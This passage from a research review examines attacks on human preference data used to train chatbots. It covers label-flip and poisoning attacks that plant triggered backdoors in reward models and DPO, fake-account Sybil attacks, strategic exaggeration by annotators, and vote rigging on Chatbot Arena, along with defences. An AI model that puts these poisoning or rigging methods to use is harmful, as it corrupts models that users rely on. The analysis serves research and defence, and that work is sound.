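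Two newer methods work on the labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each annotator is and uses this to infer a correct label from their conflicting answers, but it is designed for inconsistency rather than sabotage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) adapts DPO to withstand a limited number of preferences reversed by attackers. It describes defences against deliberate attacks on a fixed collection of preferences as a gap in earlier research. A developer who uses such a method still has to judge how many reversed preferences to prepare for, without knowing how many attackers there are.

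### Sincere users who look like saboteurs

BlenderBot's hired judges rated as good 46% of the messages that users had marked inappropriate. Some of those users may have been trying to mislead Meta, but others may have been offended by messages the judges found inoffensive. A filter based only on disagreement with the judges cannot distinguish the two groups.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 tenants rate letters written by a chatbot. Most prefer a conciliatory letter, 5,000 sincerely prefer one that insists on their legal rights, and 1,000 are saboteurs. A filter removes 90% of the saboteurs, 60% of the sincere minority and 2% of everyone else. Although it catches nearly all the saboteurs, they make up only 900 of the 5,780 users it removes, and the rest are honest. The minority's share of the sample falls from 5% to about 2%, much as if its members had been less than half as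 likely as other tenants to leave a rating.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) measured this problem with real annotators in *Balancing Quality and Variation*. They found only two suitable datasets that still included spammers, meaning annotators whom earlier quality checks had identified as careless or dishonest in their answers. In one, 123 people judged whether 350 items were harmful, and 19 were spammers. In the other, 207 people answered 16 questions about their experiences of online piecework, and 40 were spammers. The researchers ranked the annotators with three common measures of reliability and removed the lowest scorers.

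The filters generally became less accurate at telling spammers from honest annotators once they removed more than about 2% to 4% of annotators. In the piecework survey, no filter did better than removing nobody, which classifies 81% of people correctly because 81% are honest. The filters often removed people who disagreed with the others and left spammers in. As they removed more people, the remaining answers usually became less varied and their averages moved away from those of the honest annotators. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5%.

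The measures failed partly because their designers expected spammers to answer at random. Most of the real spammers had answer patterns like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always clicks the most popular answer can score well on agreement without reading a question, while a careful person with unusual opinions scores badly. A saboteur can also side with the majority on every subject except one. Sincere dissenters have no reason to hide their opinions, so a filter based on agreement is likely to penalise them most.

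A developer could instead check whether each person's answers are consistent with one another. Someone who consistently holds a minority view would pass, but so would a consistent saboteur. This kind of filter can also change the results. The one that Ghafouri and colleagues applied moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A developer could also disregard opinions and check for signs of inattention, such as how quickly someone answers. This is fairer to dissenters but would miss a saboteur who answers slowly. None of these checks settles what to do about people who exaggerate a real preference to give it more weight.

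### How fake accounts weaken trust in users

Judging a user's whole record works only if each person has one account. An attacker can open many accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Sun and colleagues point out that someone attacking a coding assistant could create automated accounts that agree to share their data.

Suppose 1% of accounts are hostile and the checking model behaves as in the earlier example. If it disagrees with seven of an account's ten labels, the chance that the account is hostile rises to 77%. If the account has only one label and the model disagrees with it, the chance rises to just 3%. An attacker who spreads 100 ratings over 100 accounts therefore gives the filter very little evidence about each one. Giving every account equal weight stops one prolific user from dominating the data, but it makes this problem worse because anyone who opens more accounts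 gains more influence.

Blocking suspicious accounts is not enough either, because a user with a bad reputation can abandon the account and start again with a clean one, which *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) calls "whitewashing". The survey concludes that the most effective protection is to tie each account to a unique real-world identity. A chatbot company can do this more easily than a network with nobody in charge, for example by requiring a payment or an identity document.

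An experiment with medical data supports identity checks, though only by analogy. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) studied a system in which several participants jointly train a model without pooling their patients' records. Common ways of combining their contributions, such as taking the median, can resist a few false ones. But with ten fake participants, the median produced a model no better than chance, and two other rules did even worse. Another defence detected the fakes because their contributions were identical, but it failed when the attackers adapted. A system that admitted only participants with verified identities kept most of its accuracy against the fake participants.

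Identity checks also change who is in the feedback sample. A tenant who is willing to tell a chatbot about unpaid rent may stop if the company asks for a passport, and some people have no suitable document. If the company does not check identities, it has to be wary of every new account, including those of honest users. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites Friedman and Resnick's analysis of this problem, which arises when people can easily get new names.

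The same source cites a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no symmetric reputation rule can withstand fake accounts. A symmetric rule treats all accounts alike and calculates trust only from the pattern of ratings between them. An attacker can copy that pattern with fake accounts, and the rule will give the copy the same trust as the original. Some asymmetric rules do work, and they start from accounts the operator already trusts. For a chatbot, those might be staff or paying customers whose identities the company has checked. If the company then extends trust to users who tend to agree with them, this first group's opinions will influence whose ratings count.

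## How much harm can someone with access to the preference data do?

An attacker who can edit the training records doesn't need fake accounts. In one experiment, tampering with 212 of about 42,500 comparisons made a reward model favour harmful answers whenever a secret word appeared in the prompt. Making the chatbot give such answers took roughly ten times as many altered comparisons. Researchers ran these tests on fairly small open models, so the results show that the attack is possible but don't establish how much tampering would get through a large company's full training process.

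### Who could alter the data

The attacker could be a hired annotator. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) based this scenario on a public Anthropic dataset in which whoever wrote a prompt also judged the two answers to it. If OpenAI's 40 or so contractors for InstructGPT had shared the work equally, each would have supplied about 2.5% of the comparisons.

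A labelling contractor manages many annotators, so it could alter far more of the data than a single annotator could. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) say that hostile people might infiltrate such contractors, but that there is less research on how feasible this is than on how feasible it is to plant text on the public web.

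The publisher of an open dataset could also tamper with it before anyone downloads it. According to *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), a model's owner usually doesn't know the full history of its preference data, which may come from hired people or other companies' AI models. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) considers a training service that reverses its customers' labels on a chosen topic.

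These papers document opportunities for attack but assume that there are attackers able to use them. In *The Alignment Illusion*, a study of image generators, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this, calling access to the annotation workforce "a stated premise of our threat model, not a verifiable fact". In the experiments, the researchers act as the attacker themselves.

### What a reversed label does

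In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, the reward model gave response 1 a 75% chance of being preferred. A vote for response 1 widens the gap between the two rewards by an amount proportional to 0.25, and a vote for response 2 narrows it by an amount proportional to 0.75. Reversing one vote therefore changes the update by 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 unit. The total is the same if the model gives response 1 a 99% chance, but then an honest vote for response 1 moves the gap by only 0.01 units, while a reversed vote moves it by 0.99 in the other direction.

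Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, proved a general version of this for a simplified form of DPO. Offline means the developer trains on a fixed set of comparisons. Reversing a given label always shifts the update by the same amount in the same direction, whatever the model has learned so far. The shift is larger when the two answers differ more, and it points towards whatever distinguishes the rejected answer from the chosen one. An attacker who knows the dataset can therefore look for a set of reversals whose shifts add up to a desired change, although finding the smallest such set is in general computationally hard.

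An attacker may want to shift the model's values generally or to plant a backdoor. Suppose annotators prefer the safe answer in 90% of comparisons, and an attacker reverses 5% of the labels at random. The safe answer still wins 86% of the time, so the model learns to prefer it. The reversed labels have little effect because honest labels on the same kinds of prompt outnumber them.

To plant a backdoor, the attacker reverses the same 5% and adds a trigger to those prompts. The harmful answer then wins 90% of the comparisons with the trigger, while the safe answer wins 90% of those without it. The model can fit both groups by learning that the trigger reverses the preference. No honest comparison contains the trigger, so the honest data doesn't counteract this lesson. Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger either, so they won't reveal the change.

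A backdoor changes the model's behavior only in conversations that contain its trigger. This makes it easier to plant and harder to notice than a general shift, but it also limits the damage. A backdoor triggered by a secret password mainly helps the attacker get forbidden answers, while one triggered by a common phrase or subject can affect people who have never heard of the attacker.

### From a poisoned reward model to a poisoned chatbot

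Rando and Tramèr tested a backdoor meant to unlock harmful answers on any subject, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Anthropic's harmlessness data. Before the attack, the smaller reward model scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test comparisons. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, that fell to 42% when the trigger was present, so the model scored the harmful answer higher more often than not. With 5% poisoned, it fell to 28%. Without the trigger, the figure stayed at about 74%.

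The chatbot was harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5% of the comparisons, or some 2,100, for the backdoor to survive reinforcement learning in both sizes of model. The attacker can't choose the chatbot's answers during that stage, so the chatbot has to produce a harmful answer to the trigger before the corrupted reward model can reward it. A backdoor limited to the subject of murder needed only 3%.

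A similar gap exists in DPO, which has no separate reward model. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes models trained on data in which 10% of the pairs favoured hostility to AI when a trigger was present. The models learned to rank the attacker's answer above the alternative, but this carried over only partly to the answers they wrote.

DPO nevertheless gained a reputation for being easier to poison, mainly because of a 2024 paper by Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* They first trained a model on clean data, then used it to find the comparisons that would disturb DPO most if reversed. On a five-point scale of harm, a Llama 2 model with 0.5% of its data poisoned in this way scored 3.42 after five passes through the data. Random poisoning gave scores of 2.26 at 0.5% of the data and 3.43 at 4%.

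The attack's advantage came from choosing which comparisons to poison. With random poisoning, attacking DPO required poisoning 4% to 5% of the data, about the same as for RLHF with a reward model. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, choosing the most harmful examples had helped little. An annotator would also struggle to pick the most influential comparisons, because this requires detailed access to a similar model, and those comparisons differ between models. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of their most influential 0.5% of comparisons, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either.

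Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried to make a model more harmful in general, without a trigger. Even with carefully chosen comparisons, they had to poison about 25% of the data, which they consider impractical. Of these experiments, this one provides the best evidence that a few dishonest annotators could not easily reverse a model's overall values.

Vulnerability also differs greatly between models. Fu and colleagues used DPO to train 22 models with up to 32 billion parameters on data in which 3% of the comparisons favoured mentioning a certain company or political subject. When the trigger was present, these mentions rose by an average of 82 percentage points in the most susceptible model and by less than one point in the most resistant. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the average rise was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter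 model and 54 for the largest. In the Yi 1.5 family, the larger model was more resistant.

A backdoor can also respond to triggers that never appeared in the data. In another test, the poisoned prompts gave the current year as 2024 or 2025. One model's helpfulness score fell from about 63 to 19 when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and it fell just as far when the year was 2027. A developer who found the original trigger and searched only for that exact wording would therefore miss other triggers, such as 2027.

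### Attacks on more than one stage of training

An attacker might also reach the example answers that a chatbot imitates before it trains on preferences. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The example answers included 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Replacing about 90 of these (2%) with harmful answers to prompts containing a trigger created a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time.

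Training on clean preferences then reduced the backdoor's success rate to close to zero, but a small amount of poison in the preference data brought the backdoor back. The table shows the results for the smallest model after DPO.

| Example refusals poisoned | Comparisons poisoned | Harmful answers when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 93% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
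| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 61% |

Sanderson and colleagues describe the second and fourth rows as two ways of using the same 1.5%, but the percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes. If the preference data held about 42,500 comparisons, as in Pathmanathan's experiments on the same collection, 1.5% is about 640 records. The split attack used about 425 comparisons and 22 refusals, so it did better with about 30% fewer poisoned records.

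With a separate reward model, neither attack worked alone, even when the researchers poisoned 5% of the comparisons. The two attacks combined worked on the larger models but not on the smallest. This seems to conflict with Rando and Tramèr, whose attack needed only the preference data. For simplicity, their main experiments also used the poisoned data in the imitation stage, which may explain the difference. But they report that the attack works without this, so the difference may also come from the models or from how each team measured harm.

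Both stages can therefore look safe when developers test them separately. Sanderson and colleagues also found a partial remedy. A round of DPO on clean data, placed between the imitation stage and the poisoned reward model, suppressed most of the backdoor from the first stage, and the reward model could not restore it.

### Does the share or the number matter?

If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the data, large datasets offer some protection. Poisoning 5% of a million comparisons would take 50,000 false records. But if 2,100 false records were enough, as they were in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, the attacker would need to alter only 0.2% of the comparisons.

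The strongest evidence that the number of planted documents matters comes from Souly and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on ordinary text mixed with planted documents, which were meant to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 250 planted documents were enough to teach this behavior and 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data.

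Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when teaching a finished chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success. The training used example answers, not preferences, and most of the added data concerned harmless requests. The number of clean refusals always equalled the number of poisoned answers, so the attack was diluted without adding more examples of refusal.

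Rando and Tramèr had concluded, on thin evidence, that the share of poisoned comparisons matters more than their number. Two passes through data with 3% poisoned gave a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5%, although the model had seen more poisoned prompts in total. But the extra prompts were repeats, and a model may learn less from repeats than from new prompts. Neither they nor Fu and colleagues varied the amount of clean preference data while keeping the number of poisoned comparisons fixed, so in their experiments the share and the number rose together.

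Fu and colleagues found that the logarithm of the number of mentions rose linearly with the share of poisoned data. For mentions of Tesla by the most susceptible model, their formula implies that poisoning 0.1% of the data would raise the frequency by only about a sixth, from a very low base, because exponential growth of this kind is slow at first. This counts against their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially alter a model.

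Mathematical work suggests that the share of false comparisons matters more than their number when the attacker wants to impose a whole pattern of behaviour. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) derived bounds on how many false comparisons this takes. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the number must grow in proportion to the size of the original dataset. Yang and colleagues also derived a bound for reversed labels, in which the number needed rises at least in proportion to how strongly the honest data pull the model away from the attacker's target. Doubling the honest comparisons that oppose the target would roughly double that pull.

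That bound suggests how both sides could be right. Honest data counteract a general shift in values, so an attacker needs more examples as the data grow. A fixed number may be enough to teach a secret trigger, because the honest data don't counteract it. The false financial news planted with user ratings fits this pattern.

For preference data, Souly and colleagues' result probably applies best to backdoors trained with DPO, which learns directly from recorded answers. It is less certain to apply to RLHF with a reward model, because the chatbot must also discover the harmful answers itself, and it should not apply to general shifts in values. A direct test would add honest comparisons while keeping the number of poisoned ones fixed, and measure the effect on the finished chatbot.

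### Checking where data came from and who judged it

A developer can record who wrote each prompt, who judged the answers and whether a dataset has changed since publication. Such records would reveal later tampering and let the developer remove everything from a source that turned out to be hostile. They would not expose a publisher who poisoned the data before releasing it. None of these experiments measured how much such records help.

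Having different people write the prompts and judge the answers looks more promising. Rando and Tramèr mention this idea but did not test it. Suppose 5% of annotators conspire to plant a trigger, and a different annotator, chosen at random, judges the answers to each prompt. Conspirators would then judge only 5% of the prompts containing the trigger, so the poisoned share of the data would fall from 5% to 0.25%. Honest annotators would judge the rest normally, which would teach the model that the trigger makes no difference.

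Having three people judge each prompt and taking the majority would help further, because at least two of three randomly chosen judges would be conspirators less than 1% of the time. But this triples the cost and, as with the datasets that keep only a majority verdict, discards the judgments of sincere minorities as well as saboteurs. It also doesn't protect against a contractor who controls all the judges or a publisher who edits the file afterwards.

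Test questions with known answers won't catch annotators who lie only when the trigger appears. Duan and colleagues also designed an attack that works with honest annotators. They made pairs of images in which the better-looking one would naturally win, but altered that image so that the reward model would associate it with something else. The annotators would then supply the poisoned label themselves. This attack requires knowledge of the software that the reward model uses to interpret images. The team's attacks, including others in which the attacker controlled the labels, had success rates of up to 97%, but the experiments did not cover text.

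Looking for unusual records is not reliable either. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried several filters. One removed the 10% of comparisons that were hardest for the model to fit, and it missed most of the poisoned ones. Another removed the 10% that were easiest to fit. It caught about 60% of the poisoned comparisons when the attacker had specially chosen them but did poorly when they were picked at random, so the developer would have to know which attack to expect.

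### Changing the training method

Some versions of DPO limit the influence of wrong labels. Fu and colleagues tested two of them on a Llama 2 model, using a trigger that made it less helpful or more harmful. The attack lowered the model's scores by an average of 30.0 points with ordinary DPO and 28.6 with rDPO, which is designed for data where some labels are wrong by accident. The drop was 22.7 with IPO, which is meant to keep a model from fitting its data too closely, but the model also changed more on prompts without the trigger. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) also describes the protection from existing defences as limited.

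Methods designed for random mistakes fail partly because an attacker chooses which comparisons to reverse. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes defenses based on how much each comparison would matter if someone had reversed it, which a developer can calculate without knowing whether anyone has. The simplest defense removes the comparisons with the largest possible effect, and a gentler one gives them less weight.

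The researchers tested both defences with a simple model on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, 30% of which they had reversed. They measured how far its choices drifted from those of a model trained on clean data (0 means no difference). When the attacker had reversed the comparisons with the largest effect, removal cut the drift from 0.155 to 0.018, and the gentler method cut it to 0.064. This is the most favourable case, because the defence removed exactly the comparisons the attacker had changed. Against an attack aimed at a particular outcome, removal reduced the drift by only 9% compared with a model that had the same penalty for moving away from its starting point.

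If the developer's guess at the number of reversed labels is too low, the mathematical guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the method discards honest data. When the attacker had reversed only a small share of the labels, the defence could do more damage than the attack. The method discards comparisons between the most dissimilar answers, and these may include some of the clearest evidence of what people want.

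A developer can also look inside the reward model. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler patterns, or features, that people can try to interpret. It identified 32 features related to safety in small reward models and scored each comparison by how strongly it reinforced safe behaviour. Removing the lowest-scoring comparisons improved the reward model's performance on safety tests. But the data contained ordinary errors, so this did not test whether the method works against labels planted by an attacker. Attackers can also use the scores. Reversing the labels of the highest-scoring comparisons sharply reduced safety while hardly changing general chat performance.

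### Why checkable answers help with mathematics but not values

Developers can avoid preference data when a computer can check the answer. In mathematics, a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one. In programming, it runs the code against a set of tests. The model is then rewarded based on the result. Sanderson and colleagues point out that this leaves an attacker with no preference labels to corrupt. Someone could still tamper with the answer key or the tests, or poison an earlier stage of training, but the developer can check the key by rerunning a test or working through a proof again.

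This protection comes from the way the developer scores the model's answers. Sanderson and colleagues attribute it instead to GRPO, a training method that compares several of the model's own answers to the same prompt. But Duan and colleagues also attacked image generators trained with GRPO, and succeeded because the scores came from a reward model that had learned from people's preferences.

A program can't check in the same way whether an apology to a landlord is too submissive, or whether a chatbot should tell a grieving person a painful truth. Written rules and AI judges still depend on the people who write or train them. If the developer wants the answers to such questions to depend on what people prefer, it has to collect their judgements, and anyone who handles the records can change them.

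## Do participants have reason to misreport their preferences?

Participants often do have reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who sincerely wants a chatbot to share their values can usually pull it further their way by overstating those values, at least if the training method takes account of how strongly people feel. They want the system to work well, but they know that other people's feedback will pull it in other directions. Researchers have worked out in detail why exaggeration works, but there is much less evidence about how often people who rate chatbots exaggerate.

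### Means, medians and exaggeration

Suppose five tenants decide how many sentences about tenants' rights a chatbot should put in its letters to landlords. Their ideal numbers are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If the chatbot uses the mean of their answers and everyone answers honestly, it will write 4 sentences. The tenant who wants 6 can get 6 by reporting 16, which raises the total to 30. In general, a person can bring the mean to their ideal by reporting the number of people times that ideal, minus the sum of everyone else's reports (here 5 × 6 − 14 = 16).

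| Fifth tenant's report | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (honest) | 4 | 4 |
| 16 | 6 | 4 |
| 0 | 2.8 | 3 |

The median is the middle report. The fifth tenant can move it only by reporting less than 4, which makes the letters worse from their point of view. None of the others can gain by misreporting either. This holds as long as each person has one ideal number and likes an outcome less the further it is from that number.

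A cap on the reports limits exaggeration but doesn't remove the reason for it. With a maximum of 10, the fifth tenant can still raise the mean to 4.8. If all five exaggerate as much as helps them, their reports settle at 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. The mean happens to be 4 again, but the group looks sharply divided to the developer when its members disagree only mildly. If only some people exaggerate, the honest ones lose influence to them.

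The median resists exaggeration because strength of preference doesn't affect it. Suppose three tenants would like 4 sentences but hardly care, while two who face eviction badly need 10. The mean is 6.4 and the median is 4. A rule that gave those two extra weight for their urgency would also give it to anyone who pretended to be desperate.

### Exaggerating with votes

People who compare a chatbot's answers can exaggerate their preferences even though they don't report numbers. The Bradley-Terry formula infers the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose one answer over another. Suppose one annotator picks a firm letter over a gentle one 75% of the time, and another picks the gentle letter 75% of the time. Their votes balance, so both letters get the same reward. If the first annotator starts picking the firm letter every time, that letter gets 62.5% of the votes, and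 its reward exceeds the gentle letter's by ln(62.5/37.5), or about 0.51.

Annotators can also cast false votes on answers they care little about. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) draws on a finding by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell that the Bradley-Terry method in effect ranks options by the Borda count. The Borda count scores each option by how many others it beats on each voter's list. Suppose three people rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C, so everyone puts C last. If everyone compares every pair honestly, A wins eight comparisons, B wins seven and C wins none. If the two supporters of B falsely choose C over A, A's total falls to six and B comes first.

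*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of research on learned voting rules, concludes that annotators become strategic once they understand how a developer combines their votes. Most annotators probably don't know this, which may protect the data for now.

### What one strategic annotator can do

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a formal definition of a training method that offers no reward for lying. A method is strategyproof if, for every annotator *i*,

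Jᵢ(π(Dᵢ, D₋ᵢ)) ≥ Jᵢ(π(D′ᵢ, D₋ᵢ))

Here π is the model the method produces from the data. Dᵢ is the data the annotator supplies when honest, D′ᵢ is the data they supply when acting on false preferences, and D₋ᵢ is everyone else's data. Jᵢ is how much the annotator benefits from the model, judged by their true preferences. Both sides are averages because people's choices are partly random. The inequality has to hold for every possible lie, whatever the other annotators report.

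The paper gives a small example of a method that fails this test. Applied to letters, the example has one annotator who cares only about firmness and another who cares only about politeness. Letter A scores 0.5 for each quality, while letter B scores 0.75 for firmness and 0 for politeness. A method that adds up the two annotators' benefits chooses A, with a total of 1 against 0.75. If the first annotator pretends to dislike politeness as much as they like firmness, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and the method chooses B. The first annotator's benefit then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

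One strategic annotator can do far more damage than this. In the paper's worst case, all the other annotators want a quality that only letter A has. The strategic annotator wants a quality that letter B has very little of, and pretends to care strongly about a third quality, which B has a lot of but nobody values. The method then chooses B, and the others lose almost everything they wanted for a tiny gain to the annotator who lied. The example is extreme because that annotator's false preference counts as much as the preferences of all the others combined. It also assumes a method that estimates each person's preferences separately and then adds them up. InstructGPT's developers instead pooled everyone's rankings, which limits how much one person can affect the result.

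Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that any strategyproof method, meaning one under which annotators never gain from such lies, will in the worst case deliver at most 1/k of the greatest possible total benefit, where k is the number of annotators. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about voting. Under that theorem, if a rule can produce three or more outcomes, doesn't use chance and never rewards lying, it must let one person decide everything. Suppose that person gets 1 unit of benefit from A and slightly less from B, while the other 99 annotators each get 1 unit from B and nothing from A. The rule chooses A, for a total of 1 unit, when B would have produced almost 100. The same bound holds for rules that use chance.

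### A remedy based on the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method that nearly removes the incentive to lie. It estimates how much each annotator values each quality of an answer, with a margin of error. It takes the median across annotators for each quality, then picks the model that does best under the least favourable values within those margins.

The most that an annotator can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each person makes, so four times as many comparisons halve the limit. Compared with the best possible model, the average loss of benefit per annotator is at most roughly

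√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

where d is the number of qualities, k the number of annotators and n the number of comparisons from each. More annotators reduce the first term but increase the second. To double the number of annotators without increasing the second term, the developer would need four times as many comparisons from each of them.

These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The model must be able to adjust each quality without affecting the others. That rules out the paper's own example of manipulation, in which the firmer letter was less polite. The first term also depends on the median approaching the mean as the group grows, which happens if opinions are spread evenly around the mean, but not if they are lopsided. If 60% of people want 4 sentences and 40% want 10, the median is 4 and the mean is 6.4 however many people take part.

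Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that the annotators represent the population. A strategyproof method gives people no reason to lie, but it doesn't affect who takes part. Every rating in the earlier flattery example was honest, but a median of those ratings would still favour flattery.

Another approach is to pay people for honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment rules that can draw out truthful opinions even when nobody can check them. Some schemes from economics charge people for the harm their reports do to others. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) looks for a way to combine feedback from many self-interested workers, such as contributors to a navigation app, that gives them reason to report truthfully. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Payments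 suit hired annotators better than users who press a thumbs-up button, and someone who cares more about the chatbot's politics than about the money can accept the loss and misreport anyway.

### Why another paper finds RLHF strategyproof

In August 2026, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They studied the usual practice of pooling everyone's votes, and assumed that the model will face the same mix of choices that the annotators judged. Under that assumption, pooled training gives each person the same average benefit as a lottery that draws an annotator at random for each question and follows that person's choice.

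If annotators always pick the answer they prefer, this lottery is strategyproof, because a false vote can only raise the probability of an answer the annotator likes less. But if their choices are noisy, annotators can always benefit from exaggerating. Suppose one of ten annotators mildly prefers firm letters and picks them 75% of the time. This adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of a firm letter. Picking the firm letter every time would add 10.

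The two papers' results are compatible because they allow annotators different ways to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that people choose noisily, so the data show how strongly people feel, and annotators can misrepresent that. When choices are certain, each vote shows only which answer the annotator prefers. Someone who always picks an answer they only slightly prefer is therefore lying in the noisy case but telling the truth when choices are certain. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe their result as complementary to the earlier one, and show that the noisy case comes close to the strategyproof one if annotators are decisive about every question. Real annotators may be far from that decisive, given how often people in the small test described earlier changed their choices within days.

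The strategyproof result also depends on how the developer uses the model. The two supporters of letter B gained by voting for C over A because only the top-scoring letter mattered. If the chatbot often had to choose between A and C, their false votes would sometimes lead it to choose C when they prefer A. Chatbot training pushes a model towards high-scoring answers in general, so false votes like theirs may still benefit the people who cast them.

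Like the median, the lottery ignores how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the loss has no limit in the worst case, when a small group, like the tenants facing eviction, feels strongly and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. They then applied the lottery to real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. None of these four datasets had this pattern, so the lottery lost only a limited part of the possible benefit in each.

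### When a machine learns from what people do

People can mislead a machine with their behaviour as well as their ratings. An assistance game is a mathematical model of helpful AI in which a machine tries to serve a person and learns what they want partly by watching them. When the machine serves only one person, that person has no reason to mislead it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) examines machines that serve several people, each of whom has a reason to make the machine favour their own goals over other people's.

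The researchers simulated two people moving around a small grid while a robot watched, inferred a single set of goals from both, and then acted on it. When the two had similar goals, the second did best by behaving naturally. When the first valued only something the second didn't care about, the second did better by acting out an exaggerated version of their own preferences. The calculation is the same one the fifth tenant used. The robot matches the average of what it sees, so a person should aim for the number of people times their own ideal, minus the total of what the others do. A computer can find such behaviour quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation won't prevent people from misreporting.

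Here again, few rules can guarantee that people never gain by behaving in ways that mislead the machine. Under a theorem of Gibbard's, such a rule must let one person choose the outcome, restrict the machine to two outcomes, or pick at random between rules of these kinds. But the theorem assumes that people lose nothing by behaving misleadingly. In a follow-up paper, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that people have no reason to mislead the machine if they care enough about the direct consequences of their own behaviour.

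Suppose three people vote on a letter style. The first values the three styles at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two vote for the second and third styles respectively. If the first person votes honestly, the three styles tie and one is picked at random, which gives that person 0.33 on average. Voting for the second style makes it win and gives them 0.4, so they do better by lying. Now suppose each person must also send their own landlord a letter in the style they vote for. An honest vote then gives the first person 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, while lying gives them 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The share of all possible values for which lying can help falls from a third to a ninth.

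This suggests that developers can trust some kinds of feedback more than others. A programmer who rejects a good suggestion to influence Cursor's model has to write the code by hand, whereas a user can give a thumbs-down without losing anything. Actions with consequences can still mislead developers, though, because people sometimes accept code or send letters without noticing what is wrong with them.

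Fickinger and colleagues present Microsoft's Tay as a real case of people exaggerating to shift a compromise. They argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where abuse has consequences. But as described earlier, it is unclear how much Tay learned from its users at all.

### Do people do this in practice?

People change their behaviour to influence algorithms. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports an online experiment in which participants acted differently when they believed it would bring them better recommendations. Even older participants, who might be expected to be naive about algorithms, did this. In a survey afterwards, some participants described trying to help the algorithm and others described hiding things from it. But they were shaping their own recommendations, so the experiment doesn't show that they would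 misstate their views to change what strangers receive.

Voters have also exploited the Borda count in real elections. Fleisig and colleagues cite research that documents strategic voting in Kiribati, a Pacific state that uses the Borda count for some elections. Nauru uses a variant in which lower places on a voter's list count for much less, and the same tactics seem to work less well there. But politicians and voters in a small country know the rule and have a lot at stake, unlike most people who rate a chatbot.

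The nearest case in AI is Chatbot Arena's public leaderboard, which ranks models by applying the Bradley-Terry method to visitors' votes. Visitors compare two models without seeing their names. A high rank is valuable publicity. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, used about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models to test how a dishonest voter could raise a chosen model's rank.

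The chosen model appears in about 1% of comparisons, so raising it one place by voting only for it could take more than 10,000 comparisons. But a vote against a close rival also helps, just as the supporters of letter B gained by voting for C over A. By rigging every vote, the researchers could raise a model's rank with only hundreds of votes. With 20,000 votes, the chosen model rose about ten places on average, compared with four when they voted only for it. It rose five or six places even when it appeared in none of the new comparisons.

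The voter has to work out which models wrote the answers. Min and colleagues trained a program to identify the model from the text, and it picked the right one out of 25 about 79% of the time. In a more realistic simulation that used this program, rigging raised the chosen model by an average of three or five places, depending on the method. Discarding votes that contradicted the models' past results reduced the effect but left gains of at least six places in the larger simulation.

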